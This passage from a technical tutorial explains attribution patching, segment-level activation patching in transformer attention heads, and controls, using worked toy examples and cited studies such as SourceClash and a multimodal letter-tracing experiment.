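The logit projection measures only what a contribution adds directly to the logits. The gradient g also includes a linear approximation of the contribution's effects through later layers. Using g to predict the results of patches is called attribution patching, which Nanda proposed as a way to decide which real patches to run.

The method takes three steps:

1. Run the donor and recipient prompts and save the segment contributions.
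2. Run one backward pass from the recipient's score to get g for every head.
3. Multiply each proposed change by the corresponding g and rank the results.

Every segment in a head uses the same g because z is a plain sum, so a small change in any contribution changes z by the same amount. The estimates for a head's segments therefore add up to the estimate for patching the whole head. Estimates also add up across heads in the same layer, but not across layers, because a patch in one layer changes the next layer's input.

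A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes roughly as much as four, however many contributions it covers. Nanda estimates that this makes patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster.

The neuron from the second section, which outputs the head's third number minus 0.6 when that is positive, shows how the approximation works and where it fails. The score here is the neuron's output, 0.19, and the proposed change is deletion. The third number is x + y, so g is (1, 1).

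| Segment deleted | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| start token | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| document | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| question | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| current token | −0.20 | −0.19 |

The estimate is exact for the small change but overshoots for the larger ones, because the neuron's output can't fall below zero. Underestimating an effect is worse for screening. If the neuron subtracted 0.8 instead of 0.6, it would be off, so the gradient and every estimate would be zero, even though a replacement that raised the head's third number by 0.1 would switch the neuron on. Nanda also considers missed components worse than false alarms, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary patch, whereas a missed component may never be tested.

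On the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small, he found that the estimates agreed well with real patches for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. He attributes this to the size of the change, since a linear approximation works best when the change is small compared with the rest of the residual stream. Replacing one segment's contribution usually makes a smaller change than replacing a whole head output, so the estimates should work at least as well for segments. The exception is a head in which large contributions nearly cancel, because replacing one segment there can change z more than replacing the whole output.

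The gradient estimate also depends on the donor. If the question's contribution is identical in both runs, its estimate is zero, even if the question supplies most of z. Zero is the correct estimate of the patch's effect, because patching in an identical contribution changes nothing, but the question may still be important to the model.

### What a ranking cannot show

A high logit projection doesn't guarantee that a patch will change the answer. Gema and colleagues compared their LOCOS ranking of heads with the results of activation patching in two models. They ran each prompt with and without a usable version of the relevant statement, copied one head's activation from the first run into the second, and measured the change in logit difference. The top ten heads by patching effect included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Most of the top heads under both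 methods were in late layers.

A contribution's logit projection can differ from the effect of patching it, partly because later layers process the contribution. If an early head copies the city to the question mark for a late head to read, its contribution might have a logit projection close to zero, yet replacing it could change the answer. A later head or MLP can also cancel a contribution whose projection strongly favours the answer.

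A tuned lens corrects some of these errors. It is a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that predicts the model's final output from that layer's residual stream. With it, two heads in layer 11 of Gemma-3-27B joined the top group, although most high-scoring heads were still in later layers. No linear correction can detect a contribution that becomes relevant only after an MLP transforms it. The gradient accounts for the MLPs in the recipient run, but only for small changes around that run.

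Cancellation causes a different kind of error. In the third section, changing the question's value vector made its contribution (−0.53, 0.01) and reduced z to (0.01, 0.01). The projections onto z then become:

- start token: 2
- document: 15
- question: −26
- current token: 10

The shares still sum to one, but saying that the document is responsible for 1,500 per cent of the output is not helpful. The norms, 0.54 for the document and 0.53 for the question, show more clearly that two large contributions oppose each other. The length of z is worth checking before interpreting its shares.

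Contributions can also cancel within a segment or between heads. If a document mentions both Lisbon and Oslo, its tokens may push the logits in opposite directions, giving a total near zero. Splitting the document into sentences would then reveal the separate effects. If two heads write opposite vectors from the same document, both may rank near the top even though replacing both together changes nothing.

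Some models compensate for damage. When a researcher disables certain heads in GPT-2 small, later "backup" heads change their attention and take over, so a real patch may show almost no effect. Nanda notes that the gradient estimate can still flag the original head as important, because it doesn't fully account for the compensation. This makes the estimate useful for finding candidates but wrong as a prediction of the patch's effect.

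Low-ranked segments can matter too. When *Contribution Weights* made sinks eligible for removal in its tests, Qwen3-8B deteriorated early as low-ranked tokens were removed. This model has several sinks, and most of the measures had ranked them low.

A sensible shortlist starts with the segments whose gradient estimates are largest in absolute value, then adds segments that rank high by logit projection or norm, and a random sample of low-ranked ones. The sample gives a rough idea of how much the screening misses. Averaging absolute values over prompts keeps a segment's effects from canceling out when it helps one answer in half the prompts and the other answer in the rest. Ranking on one set of prompts and patching on another prevents chance features of the first set from making the shortlist look better than it is. Gema and colleagues used separate sets in this way when they disabled heads.

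## Replacing one segment's contribution

Each entry on the shortlist names a head, a destination position and a segment. To test one, the researcher runs the recipient prompt again and edits the head output just before the output projection:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + (c_S^{\text{new}} - c_S)$$

The other segments' contributions don't change, and the rest of the forward pass uses the new head output. Adding the difference between the new and old contributions to z works better than rebuilding z from its segments. If the two contributions are equal, the difference is exactly zero and the logits don't change, whereas rebuilding z would introduce rounding errors from every segment.

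### Full, value-only and weight-only replacement

The three kinds of replacement from the second section give these new contributions, with primes for the donor's quantities:

- full replacement: $\sum_{j \in S} a'_j v'_j$
- value-only replacement: $\sum_{j \in S} a_j v'_j$
- weight-only replacement: $\sum_{j \in S} a'_j v_j$

In the five-token example, suppose the donor's two document tokens have weights of 0.10 and 0.30 and value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3). The first document token then has the same weight and value vector in both runs. The second is "Lisbon" in the recipient and "Oslo" in the donor, and it has a different value vector and a larger weight in the donor run.

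| Replacement | Document's contribution | Change in head output | New head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, −0.2) | (0, 0) | (0.29, 0.5) |
| full | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.4, 1.1) | (−0.11, 1.6) |
| value-only | (0.1, 0.6) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−0.11, 1.3) |
| weight-only | (0.7, −0.3) | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.49, 0.4) |

The previous section used the first coordinate as the direction that favours Lisbon over Oslo. Along it, full and value-only replacement both push towards Oslo. Weight-only replacement pushes towards Lisbon, because the head attends more to the second document token in the donor run, and that token is still "Lisbon" in the recipient run. A weight-only patch can therefore have a small or negative effect even when the change in attention matters a great deal in combination with the change in content.

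### The interaction term

The value-only and weight-only changes add up to (−0.2, 0.7), but full replacement changes the head output by (−0.4, 1.1). The missing (−0.2, 0.4) is an interaction, which appears when we expand the difference for one token:

$$a'_j v'_j - a_j v_j = a_j (v'_j - v_j) + (a'_j - a_j)\, v_j + (a'_j - a_j)(v'_j - v_j)$$

The first two terms are the value-only and weight-only changes. The third is nonzero only if both the weight and the value differ between the runs. In this example, both differ only for the second document token, where the third term is 0.10 × (−2, 4) = (−0.2, 0.4).

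The interaction can't be attributed to the weights or the values alone, so "the effect of the weights" depends on the order of the edits. Changing the weights first moves the output by (0.2, −0.1), while changing them after the values moves it by (0, 0.3). Averaging the two orders splits the interaction evenly, but reporting all three replacements is more informative because it lets readers see the size of the interaction.

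Later layers add another interaction because they respond nonlinearly to the head output. Huang and colleagues measured the combined interaction through the model's preference between two answers. For each of 256 spans of text, they compared an unedited run with runs that had new keys, new values, or both. The effect of both edits together differed from the sum of the separate effects by an average of 0.084, ignoring sign. Their formula predicted the separate effects to within about 0.006 for keys and 0.002 for values, so the interaction was far larger than the prediction error. Editing keys changes the scores before the softmax, so the attention weights in these runs still sum to one.

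The separate effects can also add up to more than the whole effect. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied how Pythia-410M responds to letter counts. Their prompts contain 50 Bs and 150 Cs, or the reverse, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct, but the counts shift the model's preference, and the researchers looked for heads whose outputs at the last position carry that shift.

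They then patched either the attention pattern alone or the content the heads write, using representative heads. A patch scores 1 if it reproduces the shift exactly and 0 if it comes no closer than leaving the model unpatched, and overshooting the shift lowers the score.

| Order of the letters | Attention pattern only | Written content only |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Cs first | 0.72 | 0.61 |
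| alternating | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| random | 0.18 | 0.85 |

All four pairs of scores add up to more than 1, and Li and colleagues warn that the two patches don't divide the total effect between them. Content matters more in three of the four orders, but the attention pattern scores higher when the Cs come first, so we can't assume in advance that weights hardly matter. The table's first row covers a single head, and the other rows cover groups of three. All of these heads were chosen after a search for strong effects, so the table doesn't describe heads in general.

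### Removing a segment without a donor

Sometimes there is no suitable donor, and the researcher wants to know what happens without the document. Setting the new contribution to zero subtracts the document's part:

$$z - c_S = (0.29, 0.5) - (0.5, -0.2) = (-0.21, 0.7)$$

The remaining weights sum to only 0.70. Attention blocking avoids this by hiding the document before the softmax. Gandikota and colleagues, for example, set the scores of the hidden positions to the most negative value available, and the softmax then rescales the rest. For a single head with everything else unchanged, blocking divides what subtraction leaves by the remaining attention mass:

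$$z_{\text{blocked}} = \frac{z - c_S}{1 - m_S} = \frac{(-0.21, 0.7)}{0.70} = (-0.3, 1.0)$$

The start token's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.57, the question's from 0.25 to 0.36 and the current token's from 0.05 to 0.07. Blocking therefore removes the document and also makes every other segment's contribution larger. Write $\bar v_R$ for the weighted average of the value vectors outside the segment. The two methods change the head output by

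$$\text{subtraction: } -m_S\, \bar v_S, \qquad \text{blocking: } m_S\, (\bar v_R - \bar v_S)$$

If the two averages are similar, blocking changes little, because the rest of the prompt supplies nearly the same vector as the document did. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) relies on this to study how many tokens a model must still attend to in order to preserve its answer. Rescaling the weights of the kept tokens can substantially reduce the number needed, though the reduction varies with the model and how much loss the test allows.

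In the five-token example, the averages (−0.3, 1.0) and (1.67, −0.67) are far apart. Blocking changes the output by a vector of length 0.77, while subtraction changes it by one of length 0.54.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares the two methods on the start token in models that control robots. Blocking changed the attention layers' output by 5.67 on average, while zeroing the start token's value vector, which is the same as subtracting its contribution, changed it by 2.96. But blocking changed the robot's planned action less, from all 15 starting states. The size of an edit at the head is evidently a poor guide to its final effect. These averages leave out destination positions with almost all their attention on the start token, about half of the positions in layer 1, so the comparison of layer outputs and the comparison of actions don't cover quite the same cases.

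If a segment holds 99 per cent of the attention, blocking it multiplies every other segment's contribution by 100. For a start token with that much attention, subtraction is the smaller change. For a document with a moderate share of the attention, blocking shows what the head would output if it couldn't attend to the document, while subtraction shows what the document's vector does when the other contributions are held fixed.

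### Editing cached values

During generation, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A researcher can swap value vectors in this cache instead of editing a head's output. For one head at one destination position, with the attention weights unchanged, this gives the same result as value-only replacement.

But the cache edit also affects every other query head that shares the edited values, and every token the model processes afterwards. Suppose a second head shares the document's values and gives its two tokens weights of 0.05 and 0.40. Swapping in the donor's values changes this head's output by 0.40 × (−2, 4) = (−0.8, 1.6), twice the change in the head that the researcher meant to test. Later layers then compute different queries, keys and values from the altered residual stream.

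In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) used cache edits to follow a small change from one token to the next. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30. Increasing one number inside an MLP in layer 29, just before the answer, changed the reply from 17 to 15. Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, and both replies begin with 1. Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that first digit, so the edit could affect the second digit only through the keys and values already cached in layers 30 to 35.

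They measured the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit, which were +0.390 in the unedited run and −0.030 in the edited one. Swapping all the affected cache entries between the runs reproduced the other run's result exactly. Swapping only layers 32 and 33 moved the log-odds by about 68 per cent of the difference in each direction. For those two layers, values alone accounted for about 54 per cent and keys alone for about 14 per cent, so at this precision there was almost no interaction. (The researchers had decided beforehand to call values dominant only if they reached 80 per cent of the joint effect in both directions. They narrowly missed.)

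The 54 per cent isn't purely an effect of the values, because swapping values in layer 32 can change the queries in layer 33. It is also weak evidence of how often such an edit would change an answer. The swap into the edited run moved the log-odds from −0.030 to +0.257 and changed the answer back to 17, but a similar-sized move in the other direction, from +0.390 to +0.104, left the answer at 17. This prompt was the only one of eighteen on which the original edit had switched the preferred answer, and it began unusually close to a tie between 17 and 15. On a new wording that strongly favoured 17, replacing head outputs still moved the log-odds in the expected direction but didn't change the answer.

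### Segments of unequal length

Full replacement works for segments of any length, because the donor's contribution is one vector no matter how many tokens the segment has. The other two replacements multiply an attention weight from one run by a value vector from the other, so every recipient token needs a counterpart in the donor. If the tokenizer keeps "Lisbon" whole and splits "Reykjavik" into four pieces, there is no obvious way to pair their tokens.

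When matched prompts can't have the same number of tokens, the researcher can merge the tokens of a name or phrase into one unit, giving it the sum of their attention weights and the attention-weighted average of their value vectors. The unit's contribution equals the sum of the tokens' contributions, so replacing all of it gives the same result as it would without merging.

A researcher who treats the whole segment as one unit doesn't need to pair tokens. The segment's contribution is $m_S \bar v_S$, its attention mass times its average value, and the researcher replaces one factor at a time. In the example, the document's mass is 0.30 in the recipient and 0.40 in the donor, and its average value is (1.67, −0.67) in the recipient and (0.25, 2.25) in the donor.

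| Replacement | Paired tokens | Whole segment as one unit |
|---|---|---|
| values only | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−0.425, 0.875) |
| weights only | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.167, −0.067) |
| interaction | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−0.142, 0.292) |
| total | (−0.4, 1.1) | (−0.4, 1.1) |

The columns differ because the second method counts a shift of attention within the document as a change in the document's average value. In that method, the weight-only row covers only how much the head attends to the document as a whole. Both definitions are reasonable, but their percentages aren't comparable.

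Cutting the longer segment to the length of the shorter one is a poor choice because it drops part of the donor's contribution without warning. One can catch this by computing the full replacement both through the pairing and directly from the donor's sum, then checking that the two vectors agree.

Extra tokens in a document also push everything after it to later positions. This can change attention weights in models that encode distance, even where the text is identical. Replacing only the weights will transfer any such difference along with the one under study.

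### Patching several layers at once

When several heads in different layers attend to the same document, replacing all their document contributions in one forward pass tests them as a group, but the edits then affect each other.

The hook has to recompute $c_S$ before subtracting it, because an earlier edit may have changed the document's contribution from the value recorded in the unedited run. An edit at position t can't change keys and values at earlier positions, since information only flows forwards through the text. But it does change the residual stream at t, and therefore the query computed there in the next layer, so the later head may distribute its attention differently. Suppose an earlier edit raises the document's weights in a later head from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.15 and 0.30. The document now contributes (0.75, −0.3). Subtracting the recorded value of (0.5, −0.2) would leave (0.25,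 −0.1) of the Lisbon document in the output.

In value-only replacement, "the recipient's weights" could mean the weights from the unedited run or those from the edited run in progress. Using the unedited run's weights prevents earlier edits from changing where later heads attend. Using the edited run's weights allows those changes, which seems more natural when the aim is to see what the model does with new content. Either choice is defensible, and a write-up should specify which one the experiment used.

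The effects of separate layers shouldn't be added up. In Huang and Liu's experiment, each of three pairs of layers alone restored 17 in the edited run, but none alone produced 15 in the unedited run. Li and colleagues allow for this by testing each group of heads together instead of summing the heads' individual scores.

### Head outputs that neither run would produce

Full replacement leaves the recipient's other contributions unchanged. The document's attention mass is 0.40 in the donor, and the recipient's other weights sum to 0.70, so the total after patching is 1.10. A softmax can't produce this total because its weights must sum to 1.

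Replacing one segment's contribution can mislead by switching on a neuron that is inactive in both original runs. Suppose the donor's scores and value vectors outside the document are the same as the recipient's. The donor's attention weights outside the document then shrink to a total of 0.60, and its head output is (−0.08, 1.5). The edited output is (−0.11, 1.6). If an MLP neuron adds the two coordinates and switches on above 1.45, its sum is 0.79 in the recipient run, 1.42 in the donor run and 1.49 after the edit. Any effect of that neuron on the answer would look like evidence about the document.

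Rescaling the other contributions solves this particular problem:

$$z_{\text{new}} = c'_S + \frac{1 - m'_S}{1 - m_S}\,(z - c_S)$$

In the example this gives exactly the donor's (−0.08, 1.5), but the edit also changes the other segments' contributions. Another way to keep the total attention weight at one is to edit the scores and let the softmax rescale the weights. Gandikota and colleagues do this in their key patch, which recomputes a head's scores for image tokens from the recipient's query and the donor's keys.

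Value-only replacement keeps the total attention weight at one but produces a different mismatch. The head still attends to the token based on the key from "Lisbon", but it reads the value from "Oslo". The question tokens may also still carry information about Lisbon. Later layers then receive contradictory information, which the model may handle in a way it never would with an ordinary prompt. Huang and Liu acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their edited states occur naturally.

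Even more caution is needed when researchers train a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that such a patch can raise a head's attention to a position even when the head reads none of the difference between the two runs, so copying the whole state would leave that attention low. Holding the attention weights fixed separates this effect from the one that passes through the values. The problem is less likely when copying a donor's actual contribution, because that vector was not optimized to change the answer.

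It helps to compare the length of each edited head output with the range the same head produces on ordinary prompts, and to repeat the patch with the attention weights rescaled to sum to one. If an effect disappears after rescaling, the document's content probably didn't cause it.

### Controls

The write-back test shows that the hook itself doesn't change the model's output. Other controls are needed to show that an effect depends on this head and this content.

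One comparison uses randomly chosen heads as controls. Gandikota and colleagues draw each control head from the same layer as the head it is compared with, because a head's depth influences how much any edit can change the output. Li and colleagues compare their selected heads with random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer. Zeroing the selected heads' outputs removed 65.5 to 91.6 per cent of the letter-count effect, depending on the order of the letters, while zeroing the random groups' outputs removed 2 to 7 per cent.

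A control head is of little use if the patch barely changes its output. In layer 33, Huang and Liu found that replacing head 26's output moved the log-odds by 0.153, while replacing head 0's output moved them by less than 0.0001. But the replacement changed head 0's output only 4.4 per cent as much as head 26's, so they leave open whether head 26 is special.

A norm-matched donor controls for the size of the edit. It is a vector from an unrelated prompt, or a random vector, scaled so that the edit is as large as the real one. The sizes should be matched after the output projection, because the projection can change the lengths of equally long vectors by different amounts. With the projection from the earlier examples, the changes (−0.4, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.4) both have length 1.17 before projection, but lengths of 2.34 and 2.02 after it.

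Two edits of equal size can have different final effects. Huang and Liu also replaced the outputs of the other 31 heads in layer 33 together. This changed the layer's output by almost the same length as replacing head 26 (1.733 against 1.739) and had nearly the same direct effect on the log-odds (0.023 against 0.022). But the final effect was 0.034 for the 31 heads and 0.153 for head 26. When they held the outputs of the last two MLPs fixed, the gap between the effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025, so later processing had created most of it.

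Random vectors are also a weak control, since most directions have nothing to do with the answer. A stricter control uses a donor that resembles the real one except for the fact in question. In the Lisbon example, a donor from a reworded document that still names Lisbon should leave the answer unchanged, and one from a document that names Madrid should make Madrid more likely, rather than Oslo.

Using separate prompts for selection and testing also matters here. Li and colleagues use separate batches, but for three of their four letter orders both batches contain identical prompts, so only the random order provides new ones.

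### SourceClash: replacing retrieved text that conflicts with instructions

Jiang and colleagues have made the most complete use of these replacements so far, in a study of models that receive instructions and a retrieved text that partly contradicts them. In one example, the instructions call for vegan cooking, while the retrieved tiramisu recipe uses eggs and mascarpone. The recipe is relevant, but the model has to leave out the ingredients the instructions forbid.

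Their benchmark, SourceClash, has 1,271 such tasks in ten areas, among them finance, law and medicine. Each task comes in five versions:

| Version | Valid answers, average of nine models |
|---|---|
| retrieved text contradicts the instructions | 25.7% |
| retrieved text repeats the instructions | 78.2% |
| retrieved text agrees and adds a detail | 72.8% |
| instructions only | 32.7% |
| unrelated retrieved text, no instructions | 1.4% |

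In the patching experiments, the run with contradictory text is the recipient and a run with supportive text is the donor. The score is the log-probability of the valid answers minus that of the invalid answers that the retrieved text suggests. The researchers measure it at an early step of the reply. For each task, they use the first step at which the difference between the runs has reached 70 per cent of its maximum and does not change sign afterwards.

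The procedure labels the segments with token offsets, then replaces the combined contribution of all heads in a selected layer, first from every prompt token and then from the retrieved text alone. Neither replacement includes text the model has already generated.

| Model | Segment | Full effect | Value-only | Weight-only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | whole prompt | 1.367 | 68.3% | 15.1% | 83.4% |
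| Gemma 3 12B | whole prompt | 2.175 | 67.7% | 12.2% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | whole prompt | 1.322 | 64.8% | 12.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | whole prompt | 1.694 | 82.6% | 8.5% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | retrieved text | 0.460 | 55.6% | 25.7% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | retrieved text | 1.247 | 52.4% | 17.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | retrieved text | 0.443 | 70.4% | 18.1% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | retrieved text | 0.339 | 84.7% | 26.3% | 111.0% |

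Over the whole prompt, value-only replacement recovers 64.8 to 82.6 per cent of the full effect, and weight-only replacement recovers 8.5 to 15.1 per cent. The shares don't have to sum to 100 per cent, because neither includes the interaction between weights and values, and the layers above don't respond linearly. In seven of the eight rows, changing weights and values together has a larger effect than the two separate effects combined. For Qwen3-14B and the retrieved text, it has a smaller effect, so the shares sum to more than 100 per cent.

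The advantage of value vectors is large and appears in all four models, but it doesn't show that attention weights hardly matter. If the contradictory text changed which tokens heads in earlier layers attended to, that change would appear here as a difference in values.

Jiang and colleagues also don't explain how they matched tokens for the value-only and weight-only replacements. A language model wrote the retrieved texts for each version separately, so their lengths can differ. The matching affects the percentages but not the full effects.

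A patch from the supportive run may bring in the right answer as well as remove the influence of the wrong one. With instructions alone, the models gave valid answers 32.7 per cent of the time, only 7 points more often than with the contradictory text, so most of the gap between the supportive and contradictory versions comes from the help that supportive text provides. Each run also generates its own opening words, so the donor run may already have begun a better reply by the step being patched. When the researchers gave both prompts the same opening words, in a check on four models, 67 to 76 per cent of the difference remained.

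### Directions outside the retrieved text

Replacing the retrieved text's contribution alone produced between 20 and 57 per cent of the whole-prompt effect. To see whether other parts of the prompt also carry the conflict, Jiang and colleagues subtracted the donor's contribution from the recipient's for each training task and looked for directions that recur in these differences. They used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. On held-out tasks, they then removed those directions from the recipient's contribution:

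$$c_{\text{new}} = c - U U^\top c$$

Here c is the segment's contribution after the output projection, and the columns of U are the directions to remove. No donor run is necessary at this stage.

Removing directions found in the retrieved text improved the score by 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model. Removing directions found in the rest of the prompt improved it by 0.63 to 0.95, four to six times as much, and removing directions found in the whole prompt improved it by 0.70 to 2.55. In the controls for the retrieved text and the whole prompt, removing random directions changed the score by only −0.02 to +0.02. The paper gives no such control for the rest of the prompt.

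The researchers conclude only that measuring the retrieved tokens' contribution alone underestimates how much of the conflict reaches the answer through value vectors. They don't claim that every part of the rest of the prompt, which mixes instructions, task and labels, has absorbed the conflict. This patch also can't show how the conflict got into those other tokens.

A related experiment separated the forbidden content, such as "eggs and mascarpone", from the wording that presents it as acceptable. Removing a direction for the content improved the score by 0.29 to 0.63, and removing one for the wording improved it by 0.22 to 0.44, so both affect the answer.

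### Effects on generated answers

A better score may not lead to a better reply, so Jiang and colleagues also had two models continue generating after the edit on 219 held-out tasks. They kept all versions of a task in the same split so that the test tasks were not used in the earlier selection steps.

| Model | Valid before | Valid after | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
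| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 51 | 5.9 (1.4 to 10.5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 56 | 68 | 5.5 (0.9 to 10.1) |

The number of replies that adopted the forbidden content fell from 149 to 134 in Llama and from 126 to 113 in Qwen. Writing each run's own vectors back reproduced all 219 outputs in both models without changing any logit. Norm-matched random donors had effects close to zero, with intervals that all included zero.

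The controls make it unlikely that the gains come from a faulty hook or from disturbing the model in general, but the gains are small. With supportive text, Llama gave valid answers on the same tasks 72.1 per cent of the time and Qwen 82.6 per cent, so the edit closed only about a tenth of the gap in each model. The lower ends of both intervals are also close to zero. The replaced contribution influences the reply, but most of the difference between the two runs reaches the answer by other routes, such as other layers, later steps of generation and the words the model has already written.

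## Tracing a contribution back to where its information began

A contribution labelled "question" comes from a vector the head read at one of the question's tokens, but the label doesn't show how the information got into that vector. The immediate source of a contribution is the position the head reads, and its origin is the position where the information entered the prompt.

In the first layer, a contribution's immediate source is also where its information began, because a value vector there depends only on its token and, in some models, the token's position. In later layers, a contribution from the question can carry a fact from the document, as the Lisbon example showed, so the easiest way to misread a segment patch is to mistake the immediate source for the origin.

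In the five-token example, suppose an earlier head copied information from the document into the residual stream at the question's position. The late head's value vector at the question, (−1, 2), might then consist of (−0.2, 0.4) from the question's own token and (−0.8, 1.6) from the document. The late head multiplies both parts by 0.25, so four-fifths of the contribution assigned to the question would have come from the document.

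| Segment | Contribution by immediate source | Contribution by origin |
|---|---|---|
| start token | (0.04, 0) | (0.04, 0) |
| document | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| question | (−0.25, 0.5) | (−0.05, 0.1) |
| current token | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |

Both columns sum to z, so the reconstruction error is zero either way and none of the partition checks can tell them apart. But the document's second coordinate changes sign, and most of what looked like the question's contribution belongs to the document. (The example assumes that the current token's value vector holds nothing from elsewhere, which is unlikely in a real model.)

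The second column is possible because the residual stream is itself a sum. Write $e_j$ for the token's original vector, $r_{k,j}$ for what earlier component k wrote at position j, and $\rho_j$ for the rescaling divisor recorded in that run. For a model without biases,

$$a_j v_j = \frac{a_j}{\rho_j}\, W_V \Big( e_j + \sum_k r_{k,j} \Big)$$

If component k is a head, $r_{k,j}$ is another weighted sum over source positions and can be split the same way. If it is an MLP, the split is no longer exact, because an MLP is not linear. This kind of relayed information may also be why Jiang and colleagues found more of the conflict outside the retrieved text than in it.

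### A worked case: finding a letter in an image

Gandikota and colleagues followed information through two sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. Each image is a row of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The prompt asks "What is the letter inside the star?" and ends with "Answer:", so the model writes the letter next.

The donor and recipient images contain the same four shapes in different orders, with eight different letters, and the two questions are about different shapes. In an invented pair that follows these rules, the recipient's question is about the star and the donor's is about the heart.

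| Panel | Recipient image | Donor image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | star, B | circle, F |
| 2 | heart, C | plus, G |
| 3 | circle, H | heart, N |
| 4 | plus, E | star, M |

Without a patch, the recipient's answer is B and the donor's is N. After a patch, the recipient's answer shows what kind of information the patch carried:

- B: nothing that affects the answer
- N: the donor's finished answer
- H: a location, panel 3, which the model then looked up in the recipient's image
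- C: the donor's request for a heart, which the model then found in the recipient's image
- E: the donor's layout, in which the star is in panel 4

Neither unedited run produces H, C or E, so these answers can't come from simply copying the donor's output.

To find the heads that bring the location to the colon, the researchers tested all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of prompts, replacing only the values in one head at a time. They ranked the heads by effect, used 100 other pairs to decide how many to keep, and tested those heads on a further 500 pairs. They call the 16 heads they kept relay heads.

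| Where the relay heads read the donor's values | Answers that moved to the donor's location |
|---|---|
| the shape word and the tokens after it | 87.5% |
| the shape word only | 47.3% |
| the question mark only | 9.9% |
| any other single token | at most 0.2% |

The single-token figures add up to much less than 87.5 per cent. This is possible because a patch counts only if it changes the answer, and several patches that are too weak to change it on their own can change it together.

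The relay heads read mainly from the word "star" when their output is split by immediate source. By these layers, the position of that word holds a location in the image as well as the word itself, and the heads appear to pass the location to the colon. If they were passing on which shape the user asked about, the patch would have produced C, but it produced H.

### Testing the link between two sets of heads

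Some component must have written the location at the shape word. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 whose outputs at that word carry the location, and they call these binding heads. Replacing those outputs with the donor's moved the answer to the donor's location in 85.9 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for random heads from the same layers.

Two successful patches don't prove that the second set of heads reads what the first set wrote. The relay heads might have picked up something else that differs between the prompts. A chained test checks the link:

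1. Run the recipient with only the binding heads' outputs at the shape word replaced by the donor's, and save the value vectors that the relay heads read.
2. Run the recipient again without the binding patch, but let the relay heads at the colon read the saved values. The answer moved to the donor's location in 89.0 per cent of cases.
3. Run the recipient with the binding patch, but give the relay heads their original values. The recipient's own answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases.

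In step 2, the recipient receives only the binding heads' output from the donor, so the result shows that this output is enough to move the answer. Step 3 shows that the binding patch has almost no effect through any other route. Together, the two steps support a much stronger claim than either patch alone. Repeating step 2 with the same heads also moved the answer in 80 to 98 per cent of cases on four variants of the task, such as asking about a coloured circle or a drawn cat.

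Going one step further back, the value vectors stop being informative. When the binding heads read the donor's image values, the answer stayed the same in 95.4 per cent of cases. The likely reason is that panel 3 has the same location in every image, so its location code is the same in both runs. What differs between the runs is which panel the heads attend to:

- Giving eight heads the donor's queries carried the request for a heart (answer C) in 81.0 per cent of cases.
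- Letting eight heads read the donor's image keys carried the layout (answer E) in 83.1 per cent.
- Doing both carried the location (answer H) in 95.0 per cent.

The request itself came from the first MLP, at the shape word. Replacing its output produced C in 98.3 per cent of cases.

The location has no single origin because the model produces it by matching the word "star" in the question against the image. The match shows up in the attention weights, so a trace that followed only value vectors would lead back to the image and miss the word.

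### Alternative routes

The relay heads read mostly from the shape word, but the model rarely fails when the colon can't attend to it. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked that link in every head, the model kept 99.7 per cent of its correct answers. It kept 90.6 per cent when they blocked only the tokens in between from attending to the shape word. Blocking both left 25.3 per cent, because the location can reach the colon either directly or through the tokens in between.

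Another of the paper's results closely resembles the Lisbon problem. At the colon, a third set of 32 heads reads the letter from the image. When these heads read the donor's image values, the model answered with the donor's letter from the recipient's panel in 93.7 per cent of cases. This alone doesn't show that the letter comes straight from the image, because the model was still right 88.2 per cent of the time with these heads blocked from the image. The last few tokens of the prompt had already picked up the letter, and blocking those tokens from the image as well reduced correct answers to 2.6 per cent.

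In the Lisbon prompt, the document corresponds to the image. A late head may read the city from the document while the question tokens hold a second copy, and patching only the document's contribution can't reveal that copy.

### Chained patches for a document and a question

Suppose that replacing a late head's question contribution in the Lisbon prompt moves the answer towards Oslo. To apply the chained test, the researcher looks for earlier heads that attend from the question tokens to the document, and replaces only their document contributions with the donor's. The researcher saves the late head's value vectors at the question tokens from that run and uses them in an otherwise unedited Lisbon run. If the answer moves towards Oslo, the question's contribution carried information about the city from the document. To test whether this information also reached the answer by another route,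 the researcher keeps the earlier patch but restores the late head's original values at the question tokens.

A check that takes less compute can come first. It blocks the question tokens from attending to the document in all layers, then recomputes their contribution to the late head's output. If that contribution barely changes, it contains little information from the document. If it changes a lot, the result is ambiguous, because blocking also makes the question tokens attend more to everything else.

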